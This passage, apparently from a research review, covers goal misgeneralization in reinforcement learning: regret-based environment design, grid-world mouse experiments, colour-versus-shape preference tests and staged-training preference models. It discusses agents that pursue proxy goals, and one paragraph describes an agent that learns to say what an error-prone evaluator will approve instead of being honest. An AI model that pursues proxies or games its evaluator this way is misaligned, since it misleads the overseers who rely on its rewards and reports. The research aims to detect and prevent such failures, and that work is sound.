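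The argument doesn't depend on the proxy goal or α, so the designer doesn't have to guess what the proxy might be. The guarantee also covers capability failures, since it limits lost return whatever the cause. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible distribution of levels must be within ε of the minimax optimum.

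If the adversary's choice of levels falls short of the worst case by up to δ, the guaranteed bound rises from ε to ε + δ. In the example where 1 level in 1,000 distinguishes the goal from its proxy, an adversary that never finds such a level falls short by 1, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

It also depends on the agent being able to see which level it is in. Suppose the levels include the corridor without an arrow, where the reward is on the left or the right and the agent can't tell which. No policy can keep its worst-case regret below 0.5 there. A mouse that loses half its return in ordinary mazes then has the same worst-case regret as one that always finds the cheese, so the objective no longer distinguishes them. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes how this stalls training. Once a policy reaches this floor,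 the adversary samples only levels where regret can't fall any further, and the policy stops improving even if it could do better on other levels. The paper proposes a refined objective to deal with this.

An adversary that selects mazes for low return instead of high regret does much worse, because it can pick mazes where nobody can reach the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, for most training distributions around 80% of the mazes in the adversary's collection were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of those from the ordinary generator. The resulting mice did badly even in ordinary levels.

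### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three worlds based on earlier goal misgeneralization tests, each a 13 by 13 grid with randomly placed walls. Each world has one generator for levels that are at least approximately non-distinguishing and another for levels that are mostly distinguishing. The experimenter sets α, the probability that a training level comes from the second generator.

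| World | Intended reward | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 for the cheese | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | 1 for the cheese | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 1 for each chest opened | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

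In the dish world, touching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish can no longer get the cheese.

The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mixture from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with shares of 0 and 1 as baselines, and tested every agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. The last column of the table gives results for domain randomization, which represents the maximum expected value objective here and draws a new batch of levels from the fixed mixture for each round of training. At lower shares, the return on distinguishing levels fell.

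The mice got low returns mainly because they pursued the wrong goal. They still did well in ordinary levels, and they scored high on the proxy in levels that separate it from the goal. In the world with keys and chests, where a proxy reward is hard to define, Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead counted the keys the mouse carried.

The thresholds may look high, given that moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough in CoinRun. A shortage of examples does not explain them. A run of 200 million steps, with 128 steps in each level, covers about 1.56 million levels. At a share of 1%, a mouse trained with domain randomization saw roughly 15,600 mazes with the cheese placed at random, and it still learned to go to the corner.

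### Searching for levels with high regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods of *regret-based unsupervised environment design*, a family that approximates the minimax objective. In *robust prioritized level replay* (PLR⊥), the adversary keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It regularly samples new levels from the same mixture that domain randomization uses, runs the current policy in them without training, and estimates the regret. The store keeps the levels with the highest estimates, and the policy trains only on stored levels.

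The other method, ACCEL, adds an editing step. After the policy trains on some levels, the algorithm makes small random changes to them, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square, and keeps the altered levels that have high regret. In the main experiments, these edits never changed whether the cheese was in the corner. ACCEL could therefore make more variants of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

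Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return. One estimator uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. The other, called an oracle, calculates the true maximum. It finds the shortest path to the cheese, and for keys and chests it checks 21,600 orders of collecting them.

When 1% of the corner world's levels were distinguishing, all the regret-based versions learned to go for the cheese, and some still did at lower shares. The strongest combination, ACCEL with the oracle, worked in all three worlds at every share above zero. At a share of 1 in 100,000, its settings imply that it drew only about 16 distinguishing mazes from the generator in 200 million steps. It had to make the rest by editing those.

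These methods take more compute. A run in either cheese world took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for domain randomization, because the adversary has to try out levels that the policy doesn't train on.

### Where the regret methods failed

Every regret-based method failed to find the minimax policy when the share of levels separating the goal from its proxy fell below some threshold, and the mouse pursued the proxy. The theorem sets no such threshold, but it assumes an adversary that can choose any distribution of levels. PLR⊥ can only replay levels the generator has already produced. When the share was zero, PLR⊥ had no separating levels to replay, and ACCEL had none to copy.

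Poor regret estimates caused a different failure. Suppose a mouse has always walked to the corner in a certain maze and never reached the cheese. Its highest return and its current return there are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is close to 1. The adversary therefore discards a maze that would have corrected the mouse. If the mouse had reached the cheese once by accident, its highest return would be near 1, and the adversary would keep the maze.

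Accidents of this kind are rare in the distinguishing levels of the keys-and-chests world, which have only three chests. ACCEL with the cruder estimator did worse there than domain randomization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's greater freedom to explore levels became a disadvantage when the regret estimates were biased. Estimating regret was already an active research problem, and is the subject of *No Regrets* (2024). The oracle avoids the problem only because the worlds are small enough to solve exactly, and nobody has a solver for most tasks that people would want a robot to learn.

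The team tested trained mouse agents in 122 copies of one maze that had the same walls and starting square but a different position for the cheese in each. Some agents that did well on average still failed to reach the cheese when it was in particular places.

### What if no level separates the two goals?

The method assumes that training can include distinguishing levels once something has identified them, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, no adversary can help. For that case, they point to other approaches, such as an agent that notices when a situation is unfamiliar and asks an expert what to do.

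The objection is weaker when the missing levels are easy to produce. In an extra experiment, ACCEL's edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, and ACCEL then filled its store with distinguishing levels even when the training mixture contained none. In a sense, the experimenters supplied the missing levels through the editor. But to write such an editor, a designer only has to allow for the cheese being elsewhere, which is much easier than predicting that the mouse will learn to go to the corner.

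The more serious difficulty is that the reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent whose training reward comes from an evaluator that can make mistakes. Even if every evaluation during training was correct, the agent may learn to predict what the evaluator will approve instead of learning to be honest. The levels that separate these two goals are the ones where the evaluator is wrong. Adding them to training would reward the proxy, and regret calculated from the evaluator's scores would be lowest for an agent that says what the evaluator will approve.

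Regret is also a poor measure of harm, since it counts only the distance from the best possible result. Suppose an agent earns 4 in a level where the best return is 10, and −4 in another where the best is 2. Its regret is 6 in both, so an adversary that maximizes regret would not favor either level. But if doing nothing would earn 0, the agent was useful in the first level and harmful in the second. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make this criticism of theoretical work that measures performance against the optimum. They propose comparing performance with the value attained if nobody deploys the agent.

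### Longer training, and which goal comes first

Training for longer also gives an agent more experience of rare levels, which helps a little. In the dish world with 0.1% distinguishing levels, domain randomization gradually stopped producing agents that sought the dish after 200 million steps. With a smaller share of distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

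Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a theory that may explain the delay. They extend a branch of Bayesian statistics to reinforcement learning and study an idealized learner that trades a policy's regret against its complexity. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

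n·G + λ·log n,

where n is the number of episodes, G the policy's average regret and λ a measure of its complexity. Early on, a simple policy with high regret can win. As n grows, regret matters more, and the learner switches to a more complex policy.

As an invented example, suppose that λ is 10 higher for going to the cheese than for going to the corner, and that a corner-seeker loses a return of 1 in every distinguishing level. The learner then switches to the cheese when nα exceeds 10·log n. This takes about 60 episodes if two thirds of the levels are distinguishing (α = 2/3), and about 117,000 if 1 in 1,000 is (α = 0.001).

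Their experiment also uses a mouse, with the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random position in the rest. The agent at first moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went directly to the cheese. It went through a stage that looks like pursuit of a proxy goal even though most of its training levels separated the goal from the proxy. A neural network in training differs from the idealized learner, and one small grid world is weak evidence for a general law. But the order of the stages fits the prediction, and it suggests that an experimenter who stops training early may record a proxy that more training would have removed.

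### A curve instead of a score

These experiments suggest that benchmarks would be better if researchers could set the share of levels that separate the goal from its proxy, in both the training and test sets.

A mixed test set can hide the failure. If a policy averages a on ordinary levels and b on distinguishing ones, its score on a test set with a share β of distinguishing levels is

(1 − β)a + βb.

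Suppose β is 0.2 and a policy scores 0.8. It could be a perfect corner-seeker, with a = 1 and b = 0, or an imperfect cheese-seeker, with a = b = 0.8. Reporting a and b separately distinguishes the two. It also makes testing on other mixtures unnecessary, because the formula gives the score on any of them.

A benchmark should train agents at several values of α, the training share, and plot b against α, because performance doesn't change linearly with α. Two methods that look equal at 10% may differ widely at 0.1%, as domain randomization and ACCEL with the oracle did in the corner world.

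At one end of the curve, an agent trained only on distinguishing levels gives a realistic ceiling. This matters in the corner world because walls cut off the cheese in about 18% of the ordinary mazes but only 7% of the distinguishing ones. Ignoring discounting, a perfect mouse would therefore average about 0.82 on the ordinary mazes and 0.93 on the distinguishing ones, a generalization gap of −0.11. Its regret would be zero on both, because regret doesn't penalize the mouse for cheese it can't reach.

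A threshold from one of these curves is specific to that environment and how it is presented to the agent. In the dish world, the agent sees a stack of grids, one for each kind of object, and the team included six copies of the dish's grid to make the dish more prominent than the cheese. With only one copy, all methods, including domain randomization, were somewhat robust even at small shares. With more copies, domain randomization became much more likely to produce agents that seek the dish, while the regret-based methods changed little. Reporting "1% is enough" for a benchmark without mentioning the six copies would mislead anyone who presented the objects differently.

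In small worlds, it is practical to sweep the share of levels that separate the goal from its proxy. Testing seven shares with eight training runs each, at 40 minutes per run, would take about 37 hours on one graphics processor. A single CoinRun agent needed 30 hours in the original moved-coin experiment, and at that rate the same sweep would take 70 days.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 environments outside its training distribution. The aim is to use an agent's training pipeline to predict its behaviour in unseen environments, including when it was trained in several stages with different goals.

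## Choosing between two objects: preferences instead of scores

A mouse that runs to an empty corner has made a mistake under its training reward, because the cheese is still in the maze and still earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues built a second maze test in which the training reward doesn't determine which choice is correct. In training, the mouse earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. The test mazes replaced this line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the mouse could match its old goal in colour or in shape, but not both.

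The mouse took the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This excludes trials in which the route to the gem passed through the red line. The mouse also occasionally got stuck in a corner. Both objects were placed at random, so a habit of going to one part of the maze can't explain the result.

### Three rules that train the same mouse

Three reward functions fit the training mazes equally well: 10 for touching any diagonal line, 10 for touching anything yellow, or 10 only for touching a yellow diagonal line. As with the two possible rules in CoinRun, training with any of them would produce the same mouse. Its average return on the 102 test trials would be about 1.1 under the line rule, 8.9 under the yellow rule and 0 under the rule that requires both.

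The return therefore has no definite value until someone picks a rule. The rule "touch the coin" still applies when the coin is on another platform, but a rule about yellow lines doesn't cover yellow gems. So Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization if the designer meant the mouse to collect lines and not gems. Moving the coin has been criticized for grading an agent on an arbitrary choice, and that criticism is entirely right about the gem and the line. The 89% measures how this network and training algorithm tend to extend a goal when the rewards allow several extensions.

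Psychologists have found that children tend to assume a new word refers to an object's shape, not its colour or texture. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, copied the experiment with a reinforcement learning agent in a simulated room. During training, the made-up word "dax" always went with a black pencil. In the test, the agent heard "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. Hill and colleagues counted +10 for the pencil, which matched in shape, and −10 for the fork, which matched in colour, and averaged over 1,000 episodes. An average of −6 would mean that the agent chose the fork 80% of the time. The average looks like a return, but it measures only the agent's preference between shape and colour.

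### Whether the mouse could see the line

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, first reran the original code and found a problem with the images. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent, so each square in the largest mazes is two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished in about half and the gem in about 20%.

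A mouse with no preference could therefore have taken the gem more often than the other object. If it went to whichever object it could see, and picked at random when it saw both or neither, it would take the gem in 65% of trials, because the gem is visible 30 percentage points more often and half of that difference is added to 50%. This is well short of 89%, so the mouse probably has some preference for the gem, but a weaker one than the published figure suggests.

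Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version. Every maze was 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends, so the mouse could always reach one object without crossing the other. The lines and gems had pure colours, and touching either object ended the episode. Training an agent took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes. Most of their experiments used 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels.

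They measured skill by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object. A trained agent took 4 on average, and a random one took 96. They measured preference separately, by counting how often the agent reached one object before the other in 1,000 test levels. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

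Most of the 100 agents trained on a yellow line strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. When the test used a green line instead, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. A true preference for colour over shape should not depend on whether the line is red or green.

The likely explanation is that the network receives the image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so a yellow line on a black floor looks the same in the red and green grids and is missing from the blue one. A network can learn to find the line in either the red or the green grid. If it relies on the red grid, it can detect a yellow gem but not a green line, so it goes to the gem. If it relies on the green grid, it can detect both objects and can go to the green line.

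To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the textured floors with black ones and offered the agents a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, and this relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56). The paper's abstract attributes the behaviour to the choice of colour channel, but its conclusion attributes only part of the behaviour to that choice, which fits the numbers better.

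One result doesn't fit this explanation. Another 100 agents trained on a red line on a black floor. The line is visible only in the red grid, so the channel should not have been ambiguous. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents also split about evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain why.

The random seed also produced a rare exception. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Training only ten agents would give about a 2% chance of finding one like it. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reported a milder version of this in image classifiers. Fifteen networks with the same design and almost the same accuracy chose the shape match 63% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between networks.

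### 276 pairs of objects

The gem test offers one pair of objects. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young offered each agent every possible pair from a set of 24.

The mazes are grids of 8 by 8 squares, in which each square is a wall with probability 0.2. Each training maze contains one goal object, which can be black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring, giving 12 possible goals. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of −0.1. Each agent trains with PPO on one goal for 3 million steps, and some agents then train on a second goal for another 3 million.

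The first analysis covers 108 agents. Twelve were trained in a single stage, one on each goal, and 96 had a second stage with one of the eight red or black goals. Brown and Young left out blue second goals because red and blue each occupy one colour channel, so the results should be symmetrical.

For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This gives 24 objects and 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. They recorded how often the agent reached each object first, and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

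They first checked whether the choices were consistent. They gave each object a score, like a chess player's Elo rating, and assumed that the difference between two scores determines the odds of the agent choosing one object over the other. If an agent takes A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at 2 to 1, it should take A over C at 6 to 1. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would break this rule, and no set of scores could describe its preferences.

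For each agent, Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the remaining quarter. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This average covers a larger set of 298 agents, including some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It leaves out pairs in which the two choice rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, which is reasonable because a rate measured over 100 episodes has a standard error of up to 5 points. Training did not reward consistent choices between objects the agent had never seen together. However, a network that responds more strongly to objects that resemble its old goal would also choose consistently, so the result doesn't require anything as elaborate as a ranking of goals.

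### Old goals persist

To find how much an agent valued a feature such as "red", Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects with that feature. On average, shape influenced the choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But this was not true of every agent. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

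Agents kept goals from the first stage after training on the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. This makes sense because the second stage contained no blue diamonds, so the agent could never lose reward by going to one. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal kept a much higher value than they had in comparable agents never trained on them. Agents trained on more distinct features also pursued more kinds of object.

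When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and limited how much it learned to value the others. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of the stages therefore mattered when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared none.

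### Predicting the choices from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from the list of goals it had trained on, without running the agent. They call their method *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. If φ is a list of ten ones and zeros that marks an object's colour and shape, the object's value is

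v = φ · Sw.

S is a 10 by 10 table of constants that every agent shares. Its main job is to set how quickly each feature gains value, and it also lets training on one feature spill over into another. The probability that an agent offered objects a and b takes a is

e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

To simulate a stage of training, the method adjusts w in small steps so as to increase

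J = p + τ·h(p),

where p = e^v / (1 + e^v) is the probability of reaching that stage's goal, and h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. Without the second term, the value of the goal would keep rising for as long as training continued. The slope of J is

(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ,

which reaches zero when v = 1/τ. Each stage therefore pushes the value of its goal towards the same fixed level and moves w only in the direction Sᵀφ. The second stage starts from the w that the first one left behind.

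A simplified calculation shows why old goals persist and shared features dominate. The fitted τ is about 0.7, so training stops when the goal's value reaches about 1.4. The fitted learning strengths are roughly 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 9 for cross. If we ignore spillover between features and start every value at zero, each stage divides the value still needed to reach 1.4 among the goal's features in proportion to their strengths.

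| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

After training on the red diamond, the two-stage agent already values a red cross at 0.8 because it is red. The second stage adds only the remaining 0.6, a third of it to red and the rest to crosses. Crosses therefore end at 0.4, compared with 0.9 for the single-stage agent, and the value of diamonds does not change because a red cross is not a diamond. Both agents that trained on the red cross value it at 1.4, so they would pursue it equally well. Given a choice between a blue cross and a red ring, however, the single-stage agent would favour the cross (0.9 against 0.5) and the two-stage agent the ring (1.0 against 0.4).

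Brown and Young fitted the method's 57 constants to all 298 agents. They compared the full method with versions that leave something out. Their loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed choice rates, which is 0 for a perfect prediction.

| Prediction method | Loss, all agents | Loss on two-stage agents, fitted only to single-stage ones | Preferred object predicted |
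|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 79.0% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 78.6% |
| No spillover between features | 0.177 | 0.207 | 75.3% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 71.7% |
| Equal odds for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

Any method that adds up separate values for colour and shape must have a loss of at least 0.125 on these data, so latent policy gradients achieves about 89% of the possible reduction in loss from predicting equal odds. When Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories, the loss was 0.153, almost the same as with all the data. The method also predicted two-stage agents fairly well from data on single-stage agents alone.

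Brown and Young also report an accuracy of 87.7%, which includes episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The 79.0% in the table excludes those episodes, so it better measures how well the method predicts a choice between two objects. The method that ignores order does almost as well, so an agent's earlier goals matter a great deal but their order matters little. Brown and Young acknowledge this and suggest that their model may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

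### Colour in 2022, shape in 2026

The 2022 mouse preferred colour, while the 2026 agents mostly preferred shape. Brown and Young attribute their result to the built-in tendencies of convolutional networks, the standard design for processing images. They cite Ritter and colleagues, and Feinman and Lake's *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018). This explanation is weak because the networks in both studies had already learned to sort objects by shape, whereas Brown and Young's agents started from random weights. Ritter's networks had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and Feinman and Lake taught theirs object names that depended only on shape.

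Other experiments with convolutional networks suggest the opposite. Hill and colleagues' agent, which had a convolutional network, developed a colour bias after learning eight colour words and eight shape words. It showed a notable shape bias only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words. They concluded that the shape bias comes from the training data, not the network design. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained three kinds of network on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation predicted the label equally well. All three overwhelmingly used colour, in ten runs each, and Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks favour cues with the shortest description. Even networks trained on ImageNet don't always prefer shape. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that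 they went by texture in 57% to 83% of cases when an image combined one object's shape with another's texture.

Differences in the mazes are therefore a more likely cause. In the largest mazes of 2022, the visible goal was between one and four coloured pixels, too few to form a recognizable shape. In the 2026 grid, each square is 16 by 16 pixels. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the shapes visible and most of their agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

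The colours of the objects and the floor also matter. Yellow fills two colour channels, and the gem kept both while the red line kept only one. Brown and Young's red, blue and green each fill one. On a black floor, a red cross and a blue cross have no channel in common. On a white floor, both appear as dark crosses in the green channel, so a network that relied on that channel would seem to choose by shape rather than colour. Procgen's mazes have textured backgrounds, which may also favour colour. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that the measured shape bias of image networks rose as the background texture became less conspicuous.

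The choice of objects could reverse the result even within one maze. Brown and Young's fitted strengths are higher for cross, ring and plus than for any colour, but diamond (3.5) is below both red (4.5) and blue (4.8). If they had trained all their agents on red and blue diamonds, they would probably have reported that colour matters more than shape. The gem test also set one colour directly against one shape, while the 2026 ranking averages over many objects.

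No experiment seems to have changed these factors one at a time. It would be easy to put the yellow line, the yellow gem and the red line into the 8 by 8 grid, and then vary the floor colour. Until someone does, the two results are better evidence about particular objects and backgrounds than about colour and shape in general.

### What a preference table reveals, and what it costs

The two agents in the worked example that learned to reach a red cross would earn the same return on that goal, but a preference table shows that one of them still goes to diamonds and prefers a red ring to a blue cross. Preference tables also help to explain some training curves. In many two-stage runs, performance fell when the goal changed and then recovered, but in some it didn't fall, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. From the return alone, a researcher might conclude that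 such an agent learned the new goal unusually fast.

The table also separates episodes in which the agent reached neither object from those in which it chose one. It doesn't show whether an agent that reached neither was lost or uninterested, so an experimenter still needs a separate test of skill, like the step counts that Ramanauskas and Şimşek used.

Filling one table takes 27,600 episodes per agent, or about 8.2 million for all 298 agents. At up to 200 steps per episode, testing an agent could take as many as 5.5 million steps, more than the 3 million in a stage of its training. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects, so doubling the set from 24 to 48 objects would raise it from 276 pairs to 1,128. An agent with consistent preferences needs fewer test episodes, because scores fitted to some of the pairs predict most of the others.

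Repeating the training with several seeds would again multiply the compute needed. Brown and Young trained one agent per training history, and argue that the many similar histories serve the same purpose as repeated runs. That is plausible for their averages, but not for single cases such as the red diamond agent, because the seed alone changed preferences so much in the simplified Maze.

A table includes only the contrasts its designer thought of. Ramanauskas and Şimşek discovered the role of the colour channels because they tried green and blue lines as well as red ones. If they had tested only the original pair, "prefers yellow" would have looked like a complete description.

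A table of preferences also cannot rank training methods, because a preference for gems is no better or worse than a preference for lines until someone decides which is right. Once a designer has decided, the training levels can reflect that choice. Brown and Young's levels do this by including a second, unrewarded object. If a red cross earns the reward and a red diamond beside it does not, the agent has a reason not to pursue everything red.
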